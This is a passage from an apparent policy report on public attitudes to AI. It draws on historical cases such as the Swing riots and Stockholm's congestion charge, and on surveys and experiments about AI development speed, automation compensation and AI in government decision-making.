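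Europeans accepted some uses of genetic engineering. Patients have taken insulin made by modified bacteria since the 1980s with little protest. George Gaskell and colleagues reported in 1997 that Europeans would accept some risk from a biotechnology application if they found it useful, but would reject even a useful one if they had moral objections to it. The first finding resembles that of the German study of AI, in which people's ratings depended more on benefit than on risk. The second matters for the claim about control, because a person who thinks it wrong for a machine to sentence a criminal may not care how quickly or accurately it does so.

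### Threshing machines

Threshing separates grain from the stalk. In early nineteenth-century England, labourers did it by hand with wooden flails, and it was the main source of paid work in winter. Horse-powered machines let a farmer thresh the same harvest with far fewer people.

On 28 August 1830 a crowd broke a threshing machine in Kent. The unrest spread across southern and eastern England over the following months, and labourers destroyed several hundred machines. They also burned haystacks, demanded higher wages and sent threatening letters signed "Captain Swing", an invented leader who gave the riots their name. The authorities hanged 19 people and sent nearly 500 to Australia as convicts.

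No polls recorded farm labourers' views in 1830, so historians have to judge their opposition to threshing machines from the riots. In *Rage against the Machines* (2020), Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth used newspaper advertisements for farm sales to track the spread of the machines, and found more unrest in parishes that had them. Farmers might have bought machines in places where relations with labourers were already bad, so the two economists also compared parishes with different soils. Heavy soils suited wheat, the crop that early machines threshed most profitably, and soil type is unlikely to have caused riots in other ways. This comparison also suggested that the machines were an important cause of the unrest.

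There was less unrest where labourers could find other work nearby, and more where they had lost access to common land. This result, the most useful for thinking about AI, suggests that labourers objected less to the machine than to going without wages in winter.

The Swing riots worked for a while. In *Captain Swing* (1969), the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé argued that many farmers gave up their threshing machines, which didn't return on the old scale for years. Steam-powered threshing spread around the middle of the century, when labourers could find other work in towns and on the railways.

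### Four conditions compared

The four technologies differed in who gained, who paid, whether anyone could undo the change, and whether people had a formal say:

| Case | Who received the benefit | Who bore the cost | Could it be reversed? | Did people have a formal say? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm's charge | Drivers, residents and the region's transport budget | Drivers who crossed the boundary | Yes, and the city switched it off for a year | Yes, in a city referendum after the trial |
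| Nuclear power | Everyone who used electricity | People near the plants, and later generations who inherit the waste | Plants can close, but contamination and waste remain | Mostly through elections and planning hearings, with referendums in a few countries |
| GM food in Europe | Mainly farmers and seed companies | Shoppers, who felt they were taking the risk | Shops could withdraw products, but modified plants can spread | Very little at first, then through labels and national rules |
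| Threshing machines | Farmers and landowners | Labourers who lost winter wages | Yes, but only the farmer had the right to decide | No, as most farm labourers couldn't vote until 1884 |

Resistance seems to have depended most on who bore the cost. The most violent resistance came from people who lost part of their living, while Stockholm's charge had a daily limit and drivers could avoid it by taking the train. Receiving the benefit was neither necessary nor sufficient for support. Nuclear power lost support even though everyone used its electricity. Eliasson points out that people who lived inside Stockholm's boundary paid more on average and saved less time than those outside it, but the city still voted yes.

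Being able to reverse the congestion charge probably helped in Stockholm, because people accept a seven-month trial more easily than a permanent charge. But Gothenburg's charge was also reversible, and voters still rejected it. Reversibility may make people more willing to try a change without making them like it.

The value of a formal say is hard to separate from the result. Stockholm's politicians had promised to respect the referendum, which may have made the charge more legitimate even to people who had voted against it. No survey here tested that. Suburban voters had less reason to feel included. Several nearby municipalities held their own votes, which had no legal force, and across all the referendums together a majority opposed the charge. (Only municipalities where polls already showed a majority against it had organised one.)

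### Which cases resemble AI?

AI has too many uses to fit any one row of the table. San Francisco's robotaxis resemble Stockholm's charge because residents can watch them work and the authorities can restrict them. A city that wanted to use AI to assess benefit claims could copy Stockholm by running a fixed trial, publishing an evaluation and holding a vote before making the system permanent. The comparison is weaker for a general chatbot, because no city can switch one on for seven months and then remove it to see what changes.

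Threshing machines are the closest parallel to job losses from AI, especially among young people looking for their first office job, but the differences are large. Today's workers can vote, and many can claim unemployment benefits. They are also spread across many employers, and a programmer who loses work to AI has no nearby machine to break. The finding about alternative work is probably the one that best applies to AI. If it does apply, new jobs should reduce opposition among displaced workers more than cheaper products would.

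Nuclear power gives some idea of what a serious AI accident might do to opinion. AI shares some of the features that made nuclear power frightening, since many people think it could get out of control and feel they have little choice about living with it. But hundreds of millions of people use AI directly, while almost nobody is personally attached to a reactor. That familiarity might soften the reaction to an accident, or make it worse if people concluded that a tool on their own phone was dangerous.

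GM food is a better guide to AI that arrives inside other products than to AI that people choose to use, such as a chatbot for planning a holiday. A customer who reaches an AI voice when she calls her bank is in much the same position as a shopper whose chocolate contained GM soya, because someone else made the choice and probably kept most of the gain. But European supermarkets competed to reassure shoppers, whereas the bank's customer may find that every other bank uses the same system.

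None of the four technologies took over decisions from people in the way AI might. Stockholm's cameras record number plates, but politicians set the charge. The cases therefore help assess the first claim, that visible benefits reduce opposition, but provide little evidence about whether people would give up control. The closest evidence on control is that support fell after Stockholm raised and extended its charge. Some people objected to the growth of a scheme the public had approved, but the larger scheme went ahead.

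### The problem with famous cases

These four cases are well known partly because the resistance was dramatic or the outcome surprising. Many technologies, such as the refrigerator, spread with little protest, so historians have less reason to study opposition to them. Others failed so early that the public never had a chance to get used to them.

Stockholm is an unusual case. Edinburgh voted on a congestion charge before trying one, and a clear majority rejected it, according to *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging* by Transport & Environment, which campaigns for cleaner transport. Eliasson lists Manchester, Copenhagen and New York as other cities where attempts to introduce a charge had failed by 2014, though New York started charging in January 2025. If Stockholm had voted in 2005, when support was 34%, the charge would almost certainly have lost, and people would not now cite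 the city as evidence that the public comes to accept such changes.

London's experience suggests that Stockholm wasn't a fluke. T&E reports that opposition there mostly disappeared once the charge took effect, and Börjesson and colleagues cite similar findings from Norwegian toll roads. But in all these places the government was confident enough to go ahead, perhaps because it expected the scheme to work well there. Support might not have recovered in the cities that abandoned their plans.

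Four cases also can't show which of the four conditions matters most. Even if each condition had only two values, there would be 16 combinations, and these cases cover at most four. Stockholm had a low cost, a reversible trial and a referendum, so its example can't show whether two of these would have been enough.

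## What would people give up for faster economic and medical progress?

When pollsters make Americans choose between developing AI carefully and developing it quickly, about three-quarters or more choose careful development, even when told that other countries might get ahead. But pollsters rarely tell respondents how much income they might lose or how many more years they might wait for a new drug if development were slower. The polls therefore measure which goal people put first much better than how much they would give up for it.

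### Careful or fast?

In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters whether they preferred a careful approach to AI that manages its potential risks or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach and two in ten chose the rapid one.

Gallup asked adults to choose between the government keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and the fastest possible development, even if that meant fewer rules. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed, and 11% were unsure. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) dates that result to September 2025. Gallup surveyed 3,152 adults for a new edition in June 2026. Its summary, *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), reports less optimism about AI's effect on the economy and jobs but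 gives no newer figure for this question.

Three other polls asked similar questions. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) covered an Axios Harris poll about how businesses should develop AI. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reported a poll on what regulation should put first. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covered a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults.

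| Poll | Careful option | Fast option | Careful | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Get AI right, even if progress is slower | Advance rapidly | 77% | 23% |
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep safety rules, even if development is slower | Develop as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% | 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop carefully to manage risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80% | about 20% |
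| Fox News, May 2026 | Protect the public interest | Promote innovation | 80% | 19% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Develop AI safely and responsibly | Stay ahead of the rest of the world | 73% | 23% |

These results are lopsided, but almost nobody opposes doing something "safely and responsibly." Support falls when the careful option seems to require a bigger sacrifice. In the same Reuters/Ipsos poll, only 55% said that slowing AI development would be a good thing, while 13% called it a bad thing and the rest were unsure or didn't answer.

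Support for a full pause is lower again. The company Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico that September. Between 45% and 51% in each country thought AI was advanced enough and that work on more powerful models should pause, according to *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) by the Ukrainian outlet IRTAFAX. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few of the 2,051 American adults in a CBS/YouGov survey wanted to stop AI completely, although people generally wanted it to slow down.

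All three September surveys took place within about a week, so a change in the news probably doesn't explain the differences. The questions weren't identical and one survey covered six countries, but, as you'd expect, support falls as the limits on AI get stricter. Most people want caution, about half want a slowdown or a pause, and hardly anyone wants to give AI up.

Answers also depend on the alternative offered. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours AI regulation, describes a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. It covered a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's and a ban on data centres (buildings full of the computers that run AI) in the respondent's area, each set against two different alternatives.

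| Ban | Alternative | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| More powerful AI systems | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| More powerful AI systems | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Local data centres | Data centres with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% |
| Local data centres | Data centres with AI safety rules and job protections | 38% | 47% |

Support for banning more powerful AI fell from 63% of voters to 21% when people could choose rules instead, so a headline reporting only the first figure would be accurate but very misleading. The respondents were internet volunteers, and the survey described the rules attractively, for instance as a way to prevent bioweapons. But a 42-point drop is too large for these problems to fully explain, and support fell for both bans in the survey.

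### What if the question mentions China, cures, jobs or money?

Mentioning China seems to affect which voters choose speed more than how many of them do. In Fox's December poll, which mentioned China, voters under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to want a careful approach. In its May poll, which offered "innovation" instead, the pattern reversed, and 66% of voters under 30 put protecting the public first, compared with 88% of the oldest group.

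This may be because older people care more about the United States leading the world in AI. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults, 56% of people aged 65 and over said this was extremely or very important, compared with 26% of adults under 30. A warning about China gives older people a reason to hurry that many younger people don't share. The two Fox questions also differed in other ways, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

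In an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead as a result (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). More Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, but by a smaller margin than other voters did. People who voted for Trump in 2024 were more divided. In the Public First survey, 44% of them favoured a pause and 40% favoured carrying on, and almost half said the United States mustn't fall behind other countries even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

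CBS found that most people thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, but its respondents also wanted development to slow down. These goals are hard to combine unless the country has a comfortable lead, and few Americans think it does. In the Pew survey, 12% said the United States was ahead and 36% said China was. Some people may hope that both countries will slow down together. Others probably haven't compared their two answers, since no interviewer asked them to.

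Hopes for medicine are one reason people don't want to stop AI. Most people in the CBS survey thought it could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs. In the Public First survey, people chose between the pause and continued work on powerful models that would bring large benefits to humanity. Between 31% and 40% chose to continue, depending on the country, which is a larger share than chose speed in any of the five polls in the first table. However, "benefits to humanity" is vague, and pausing AI development is a bigger demand than proceeding carefully, so the promised benefits may not explain the difference.

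None of these polls asked people to choose between a faster cure and a safer one. Quinnipiac University's question about medical scans came closest. Even if AI proved more accurate than a human, 81% would want both, 14% would rely on a human alone, and 3% would rely on AI alone. However, the question attached no downside to choosing both.

Reading about AI's benefits can also change what people want the government to do. In an online experiment with 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*) found that reading about ways AI could help the environment made people more optimistic, lowered their support for regulation and raised their support for subsidies to help people adopt AI-enabled technology. This goes further than most evidence on the first claim, because the message reduced demand for rules as well as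 worry. However, those rules weren't necessarily ones that keep humans in charge, and one online experiment can't show whether the effect lasts.

Worry about job losses, by contrast, is associated with more negative views of AI. In the CBS survey, people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other respects, and worry about jobs was especially common among those who wanted the government to restrict AI. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* reports that three-quarters of Americans who were very worried about job losses were pessimistic about AI's future impact, compared with about a third of those who weren't worried at all. Fear of job losses may turn people against AI, or people who already dislike AI may expect it to have bad effects of all kinds, as the affect heuristic predicts.

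None of these forced choices offered people more personal income, such as an extra $2,000 a year in exchange for looser safety rules. Voters might not believe such a promise anyway. In early 2026, 14% of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on household utility costs over ten years and 38% expected a negative one, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026).

### Working out what people would pay

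In many polls, including the AP-NORC survey that Labow reported, people rate goals one at a time. These ratings don't measure how much of one thing a person would give up to get a given amount of another.

Suppose two voters both call AI safety and economic growth "very important", but one would give up $50 a year to have independent experts test AI systems and the other would give up $5,000. If a pollster makes them choose between safety and growth, both may choose safety. A politician deciding how much testing to require would learn nothing from either question about how much the public would pay.

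A conjoint experiment can recover the exchange rate, provided that one of the randomly varied features is an amount. Imagine that people choose between policies that differ in whether independent experts test AI systems and in how many years new medicines are delayed. If testing makes a policy 15 percentage points more likely to be someone's choice, and each year of delay makes it 5 points less likely, then:

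acceptable delay = 15 ÷ 5 = 3 years

On average, people would accept up to three years' delay in return for testing. (These numbers are invented, and the sum assumes that the third year matters as much as the first.)

The best recent conjoint study of AI policy, a seven-country experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg, found a 12-point preference for safety over innovation. About half of the pairs must have contained two proposals with the same goal, so in the remaining pairs people picked the safety proposal a little over 60% of the time. That preference is clear but much weaker than the 80% in the Fox and Gallup polls.

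Part of the difference comes from including India and China, where the preference for safety was weakest. The format probably matters too. Respondents to the Fox polls chose only between care and speed, while people in the experiment also had to consider who would write the rules and whether those rules would be national or international. Some of them will have chosen for those reasons, or without reading closely.

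The experiment does show how people trade one feature of a proposal for another. Changing who wrote the rules shifted choices by about 3 points, and so did changing the level at which they were written. If the effects are additive, a safety proposal with the less popular version of both other features would still beat an innovation proposal with the more popular versions, by about 56% to 44%. The preference for safety was about as strong whether the rules covered workplaces, policing or warfare.

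But "innovation" and "safety" were labels without amounts attached, so the results can't be converted into dollars or years. When participants rated each proposal separately, even those aimed at innovation scored above the midpoint of the scale on average, so people didn't reject innovation.

The average trade-off people accept can also hide disagreement between those who gain and those who are harmed. Dong and co-authors asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain how much accuracy they would sacrifice for faster AI decisions on welfare benefits. The public generally tolerated a modest loss of accuracy, but people who claim benefits were less willing to accept AI in the system. A government that relied on the overall average would set the error rate mainly to suit people who would never suffer from the errors.

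*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates what a perfectly informed government should do about AI that would raise economic growth to 30% a year but might wipe out humanity. The model assumes that an extra dollar matters less as people get richer, and in its main setting a dollar is worth about a third as much to someone who consumes twice as much. Even enormous wealth therefore justifies only a very small risk of extinction, and the government would develop the AI only if the immediate risk were below 0.28%. If nobody could halt development, the government would spend at least 10% of all consumption on safety every year, even if the risk were near the bottom of experts' estimates.

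The public doesn't seem to reason this way. In the six countries Public First surveyed, 55% to 65% of people saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, a larger share than wanted a pause in any of those countries. So some people saw such a risk but didn't want a pause. They may doubt that a pause would help, or they may use "moderate" loosely. The model also depends heavily on its assumptions, including how much weight to give future generations. Still, someone who seriously believed AI had a 5% chance of causing extinction would have to value economic growth very highly to want development to continue.

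### Would compensation make automation more acceptable?

AI could make a country richer but still leave some workers, such as translators or truck drivers, worse off. Governments could tax some of the gains and spend the money on retraining, a basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work) or a public dividend that pays citizens a share of AI profits. If people oppose AI mainly because they expect to lose money, these policies should make them more willing to accept it.

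Many people expect the gains to be unevenly shared. In Fox's December poll, 44% of voters thought AI would increase income inequality over the next five years, 20% expected a decrease, and 35% expected no difference. According to Tech Newsday, 69% of people who doubted that the benefits would be widespread were pessimistic about AI.

Baobao Zhang, a political scientist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran three experiments to test whether people who learn about automation will demand help from the government. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) explains that people often blame trade and immigration for job losses, even though automation is a bigger threat to jobs. Zhang gave people information about jobs at risk from automation to see whether they would become less hostile to trade and immigration and more interested in preparing workers for change.

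Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) reports that greater awareness of automation did not reduce opposition to globalisation or increase support for policies to prepare workers. The information participants received corrected their beliefs about the threat from automation but barely changed what they wanted the government to do. The experiments took place before ChatGPT, when fewer office workers had reason to feel threatened, so the result might be different today.

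*Workers' Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023), a column republished by Naked Capitalism, describes another experiment, in which fear of automation did change some demands. Workers who feared automation wanted higher taxes and more redistribution, and they planned to join a union rather than learn new skills or change occupation. This partly fits Zhang's findings, because Zhang's participants weren't drawn to preparing for new work either.

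Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, found that people who worried about technology in the workplace wanted to slow it down, but found little sign that they wanted more compensation than others did. If this is right, compensating people who lose out may not satisfy those who are most worried, because they would rather keep their jobs than be paid for losing them.

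Retraining is popular when pollsters simply ask about it. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 66% of adults supported on-the-job programmes to teach workers AI skills. People may support such help even when they don't feel at risk themselves. In the experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, using generative AI raised support for progressive social policy without making people feel more at risk, which suggests that concern for society mattered more than self-interest.

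These studies test whether fear of automation makes people want compensation. There is much less evidence on whether compensation makes people accept automation. The AI Policy Institute's data-centre question comes closest to testing this. Support for a local ban was 19 points lower when the alternative came with AI safety rules and job protections such as retraining. This suggests that such offers can reduce opposition even when they don't address a data centre's noise or its effect on electricity bills. But because the survey offered safety rules and job protections together, it's impossible to tell whether the job protections had any effect. Researchers could find out with a conjoint experiment that varied the two separately. They could also include a cash dividend to estimate how large a payment would have the same effect as a job guarantee.

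The form of compensation may matter as much as the amount. In a global dialogue on sharing the wealth from AI, the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* asked people to consider a society that guarantees everyone an income and one that guarantees everyone work. One comment in favour of income, which 62% of participants agreed with, said that people can do meaningful things without having to work to survive. An opposing comment said that people need to be busy and that being paid to do nothing would make them lazy. Agreement with that comment was 74% among participants aged 56 to 65 but only 14% among Buddhist participants. A monthly payment would not fully compensate people who share that view for losing a job, because it would replace only their wages.

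## How much public decision-making would citizens hand to AI?

Many people would let AI do more of a government's routine work, but most turn against it when they read that officials can no longer explain its decisions, correct them or take the work back. Attitudes to AI decisions by the state need to be studied separately from attitudes to those by companies, because taxpayers cannot switch to another tax office.

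### Can people understand, reverse and challenge the decision?

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, start from a standard problem with delegation: whoever hands over a task has trouble checking the work. They argue that AI makes three parts of this problem worse:

- Assessability: can anyone understand how the system reached its decision?
- Dependency: could the government take the task back, or has it lost the staff who knew how to do it?
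- Contestability: can someone who thinks the decision is wrong get it changed?

The scoring system in Polish job centres failed the third test because jobseekers couldn't appeal, but it passed the second because the government was able to scrap it.

To test how people react to these problems, the researchers recruited 1,201 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They analysed the answers of 1,198. Each participant read three short texts, about tax returns, welfare claims and bail (releasing a defendant before trial). In each text, the researchers asked readers to imagine that their own country worked this way.

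Each text had five versions, and participants were randomly assigned to see one. The first described people doing the work, with delays or inconsistent decisions. The second described AI doing the work or helping with it, and listed the benefits. The other three repeated those benefits and added a paragraph about one of the three problems.

In the benefits version of the tax text, AI checks each return in seconds, catches misplaced decimal points and speeds up refunds. In the dependency version, the tax office has also laid off many of its auditors, so when the AI makes systematic errors with self-employed people's returns, nobody knows enough to find the cause. In the contestability version, an official must still sign each assessment but has no time to read it. AI also handles the first objection, so a taxpayer has to sue to reach a human. In the assessability version, the manufacturer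 keeps the system's rules secret, and even the tax office isn't sure how it decides.

After each text, participants rated their trust in government and their feeling that people were losing control of its decisions, both on scales from 1 to 7. These are the averages across all three topics:

| Text | Trust in government | Felt loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| People do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
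| AI, with benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI, with benefits but little chance to challenge it | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI, with benefits but no way to understand it | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Reading about AI's benefits raised trust by half a point, but the average stayed below the scale's midpoint of 4. Participants also felt less in control after reading the text, even though it mentioned no problems. Wuttke and colleagues suggest that AI in government may feel alien no matter how well it works.

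Their pre-test, with 301 other people, suggests a simpler explanation. Many readers seem to have worked out for themselves that a government which relies on AI may find it hard to stop. Among people who read only about the benefits, agreement that the government could no longer function effectively without AI rose by 0.81 points, about half the 1.57-point increase among people who read the dependency text.

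### Did the participants want less AI?

Participants also said whether the state should use more AI, less AI or about the same amount. After the text about people doing the work, 45.4% wanted more AI, compared with only 23% after the text about AI's benefits. After each of the three texts about problems, between 65.6% and 70.5% wanted less AI.

The paper also gives 45.4% as the share who felt a loss of control after reading about people doing the work. Both figures could be right, although the repetition looks like a copying error. Working back from the results in the appendix gives about 44% for the first and 47% for the second, so if one is wrong, it is unlikely to be far off.

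The fall from 45.4% to 23% fits the thermostat model of opinion and need not mean that people rejected AI. Someone who wants AI to check tax returns, and has just imagined a country where it does, has no reason to ask for more. The people who wanted less had just imagined a system that officials could barely supervise, so they may still have wanted a good deal of AI, but less than in that system or on different terms.

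Support for AI also varied by topic. According to the statistical models in the appendix, about 55% of people who read about human welfare officials wanted more AI, compared with 45% for tax and 32% for bail. Support may have been lowest for bail because a bail decision can put someone in jail. The welfare text also described waits of four to six weeks and real hardship, so people may have seen more for AI to improve.

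Wuttke and colleagues say their results hold for all three topics, but this slightly overstates the findings on welfare, where the texts about dependency and contestability didn't lower trust by a statistically clear amount compared with the text about human officials. The benefits text also didn't clearly increase the feeling of lost control.

Part of the reason is that the benefits raised trust by 0.67 points in the welfare case, compared with about 0.4 for tax and bail. Adding a problem then cut trust by roughly 0.8 to 1.1 points whatever the topic, so trust in the welfare system ended up closer to where it began. The larger benefit did much less to limit people's feeling of lost control, which still rose by more than a point. This supports treating the two claims about AI separately, because benefits can make people think better of a government that uses AI without making them feel that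 they are still in control.

### Will success lead to failure?

Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success". In this scenario, AI first makes public services faster and cheaper, which wins trust and encourages governments to use more of it. As its use spreads, people discover they can't understand, reverse or challenge its decisions, and trust falls below its original level.

The experiment offers some support for the beginning and end of this story but doesn't test the middle. Different people read different texts on the same day, and nobody took part again months later, after getting used to the system or being harmed by one of its mistakes. The experiment also couldn't show whether early success leads governments to expand their use of AI. If anything, people who read about the benefits were less likely to ask for more use of AI, although a government might expand its use anyway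 while voters were content.

The backlash the researchers predict also depends on people finding out about the problems. The researchers told participants about them, but a taxpayer who gets a quick refund may never hear that the auditors have gone. In Poland, it took state auditors and the Human Rights Commissioner to bring the scoring system's faults to the courts and the public. Without such watchdogs, the public might stay satisfied while its control shrank. That would be worse than a backlash, which at least gives politicians a reason to fix the system.

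The wording of the texts probably made the reactions stronger. They described the problems as facts, used phrases such as "dangerously dependent", and included no reply from the government. Real governments would answer their critics, and some people would believe the government. One tax text also said that an "anonymous machine" made the most important decisions, and participants then rated a statement about "anonymous forces" controlling decisions that affect them. This similar wording can't be the main explanation for the reactions, because the other texts about problems had effects just as large.

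The text about human judges was also unflattering. It said that inconsistent bail decisions had reduced public trust, so some of AI's apparent gain in trust may instead have been a loss of trust in judges caused by this text.

The experiment also lacked a version in which people ran an equally unaccountable office. Trust would presumably also fall in a welfare department that used no AI but kept its rules secret and laid off the staff who heard appeals. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much participants objected to AI and how much to a government that wouldn't explain itself or admit mistakes.

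Some evidence suggests that safeguards increase support. In a 2023 experiment by Horvath and colleagues, British people were more supportive of AI-based public services that were accurate, transparent and easy to appeal against, and less supportive when private companies were involved. However, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a study of AI in city services in which general information about ethical AI had little effect on trust or support. People's existing privacy concerns and trust in government mattered more.

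### Should AI help politicians or replace them?

Giving AI the decisions of members of parliament (MPs) would be a much larger step than giving it those of tax officials, because MPs make the rules that tax officials apply, and voters can remove MPs who make bad ones.

Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, asked people in the United Kingdom and Japan about both AI that advises MPs and AI that decides for them. They ran the surveys online in November 2024 and analysed 990 British and 2,117 Japanese responses. On their scale, 1 means "do not support at all" and 5 means "support completely":

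| Proposal | United Kingdom | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| AI supports parliamentarians to take better decisions | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| AI or robots take decisions for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

Even AI that only helps politicians scored below the midpoint of 3 in both countries. In the United Kingdom, almost half of respondents gave AI that helps the lowest score, and nearly four in five gave that score to AI that makes the decisions.

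These figures may make opinion look firmer than it is. The researchers left out anyone who answered "don't know" or skipped a question used in the analysis, which removed a quarter of the British sample. The word "robots" could also have made some people think of science fiction rather than software that drafts a budget.

People who saw more benefits in AI were more supportive of using it to help MPs, but the link was weaker for AI that decides. Respondents rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that AI has many beneficial applications. In the United Kingdom, each extra point of agreement went with 0.23 points more support for AI that helps MPs and 0.08 points more for AI that decides. In Japan, the figures were 0.18 and 0.07.

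A British respondent who fully agreed that AI is beneficial, but was otherwise average, would score only about 1.6 out of 5 on support for letting AI decide. So many people chose the lowest score that there was little variation to explain. Even after allowing for that, the link between believing AI is beneficial and supporting AI that decides was at most about half as strong as the link with supporting AI that helps.

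There is some evidence for the opposite view in Japan, where people who felt they knew how AI could help them were more supportive of both proposals, by about the same amount. Someone who gave the highest answer to both this question and the one about benefits would score about 2.9 on letting AI decide, which is close to neutral. In some countries, familiarity might therefore make people more willing to give up control, although a single survey can't show whether the familiarity or the willingness came first.

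Compared with people without degrees, British graduates were more supportive of AI that helps MPs and more opposed to AI that replaces MPs' judgement.

### Would people accept a decision that went against them?

Any system of government has to disappoint some people. Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for those people's willingness to accept the result as legitimate. AI could weaken that consent if people blame a machine for their defeat, or strengthen it by helping them understand why others disagreed.

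Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues tested the second possibility with 181 people in the United States (*AI and Collective Decisions*, 2026). Participants voted on three proposals about work, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, and then saw a result, which always went against them.

In this study, AI interviewed about half of the participants by voice for 45 minutes beforehand, but it didn't make the decisions. Separately, about half could explore a map of the people it had interviewed, arranged by how strongly an AI model predicted each would support the proposal. Clicking on a person played a recording of them talking about their life and views. For example, someone who wanted companies to hire locally first could listen to a health worker describe staff shortages.

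People who saw the map trusted the outcome more, by 0.71 standard deviations, and said they understood the decision better. They were also somewhat more willing to abide by it, though the evidence for this is weaker. An interview with AI made people feel more heard but didn't clearly increase their trust.

Combining the interview and the map was less successful, with the map raising trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations among people who had done the interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people had invested more and so took defeat harder. The groups were small, so the finding needs replicating, but it is a warning to governments that plan to ask thousands of citizens for their views and then overrule them.

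The map's success may have little to do with AI. People who didn't see the map got only the result and a brief reason, and some wondered whether the other participants were real. A well-edited page of human testimony might have helped just as much, although AI makes it far cheaper to interview thousands of people.

The researchers fixed the outcomes in advance so that everyone lost, and chose which people appeared on the map to match. That was a sensible way to study losers, but it means the map increased trust in a process where the votes changed nothing. Governments could use similar tools to make people feel consulted without giving them any influence, so somebody independent would need to check that the votes counted.

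### Who would rather have an algorithm than a politician?

Other surveys have found far more enthusiasm for AI in parliament. In 2021, researchers at IE University in Spain asked people in 11 countries about replacing some national legislators with an AI that had access to citizens' data. About 51% of the Europeans were in favor. Support reached 66% in Spain, but 69% of British respondents opposed the idea.

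The Russian recruitment website SuperJob asked a similar question in spring 2026, in a poll of 1,600 working-age and older Russians in the labour market. *Каждый второй россиянин готов заменить госслужащих на ИИ* (CNews, 2026) reports that 54% favoured giving some seats in the national parliament to AI and 46% opposed it, while 55% favoured replacing government officials with AI. Support for replacing officials was higher among people aged 45 and over (63%) than among those under 35 (50%), whereas in the United Kingdom and Japan older people were less willing to let AI decide.

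Both parliamentary questions made the idea sound fairly safe, because AI would get only some of the seats and humans could presumably still outvote it. In the Russian question, the AI would also analyse voter data to defend citizens' interests. Respondents could approve of this without believing that a real system would do it. SuperJob's published results have no neutral category, so some undecided people probably chose yes or no.

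Participants' comments are more revealing than the percentages. Supporters said that AI doesn't take bribes or get tired. Opponents asked who would go to prison for a fatal error. One predicted that new officials with access to the AI's settings would replace the old ones. This is perhaps the best objection to the idea, because someone would still have to choose what the software should try to achieve, and voters may find that person harder to identify and remove than a politician.

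Decision-makers with nothing to gain appealed to people long before modern AI. In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), the American political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse argued that many people dislike the arguments and compromises of politics and suspect politicians of serving themselves. These people would rather leave decisions to capable people with nothing to gain, and think about politics only when something goes wrong.

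In a 1998 national survey, 86% of Americans agreed that elected officials should stop talking and take action. But only 31% agreed that the government would run better if independent, unelected experts made the decisions, and 32% said the same of successful business people. Nearly half agreed with at least one of the last two statements.

In Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's account, people want disinterested experts to make decisions, but they also want to be able to step in when they need to. An algorithm might seem like the ideal disinterested expert, since it has no career to protect and no donors to please. But a voter can ignore a competent official for years and still expect somebody to remove him if he turns out to be corrupt. Voters can't expect the same of an AI system that the government can't run without.

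People who want experts in charge might also change their minds if politics were better. Michael Neblo and colleagues reported in 2010 that many Americans who were fed up with ordinary politics were keen to join serious discussions with their representatives. If so, support for AI politicians comes partly from dissatisfaction with human politicians.

### Why do the surveys disagree?

If people choose AI because they distrust politicians, those who trust the government least should be the most eager to let AI decide. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) proposes a similar link for personal advice. Its participants chose whether an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest should guide them in 30 situations, such as wanting revenge on someone.

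The British and Japanese results don't show this pattern in politics. British respondents' trust in government made no clear difference to whether they would let AI decide, and Japanese respondents who trusted their government were slightly more willing. A Thai study in the review of public attitudes similarly found that trust in government AI depended largely on trust in the government. Distrust could still explain some of the support in Russia or Spain, but the published percentages can't show that.

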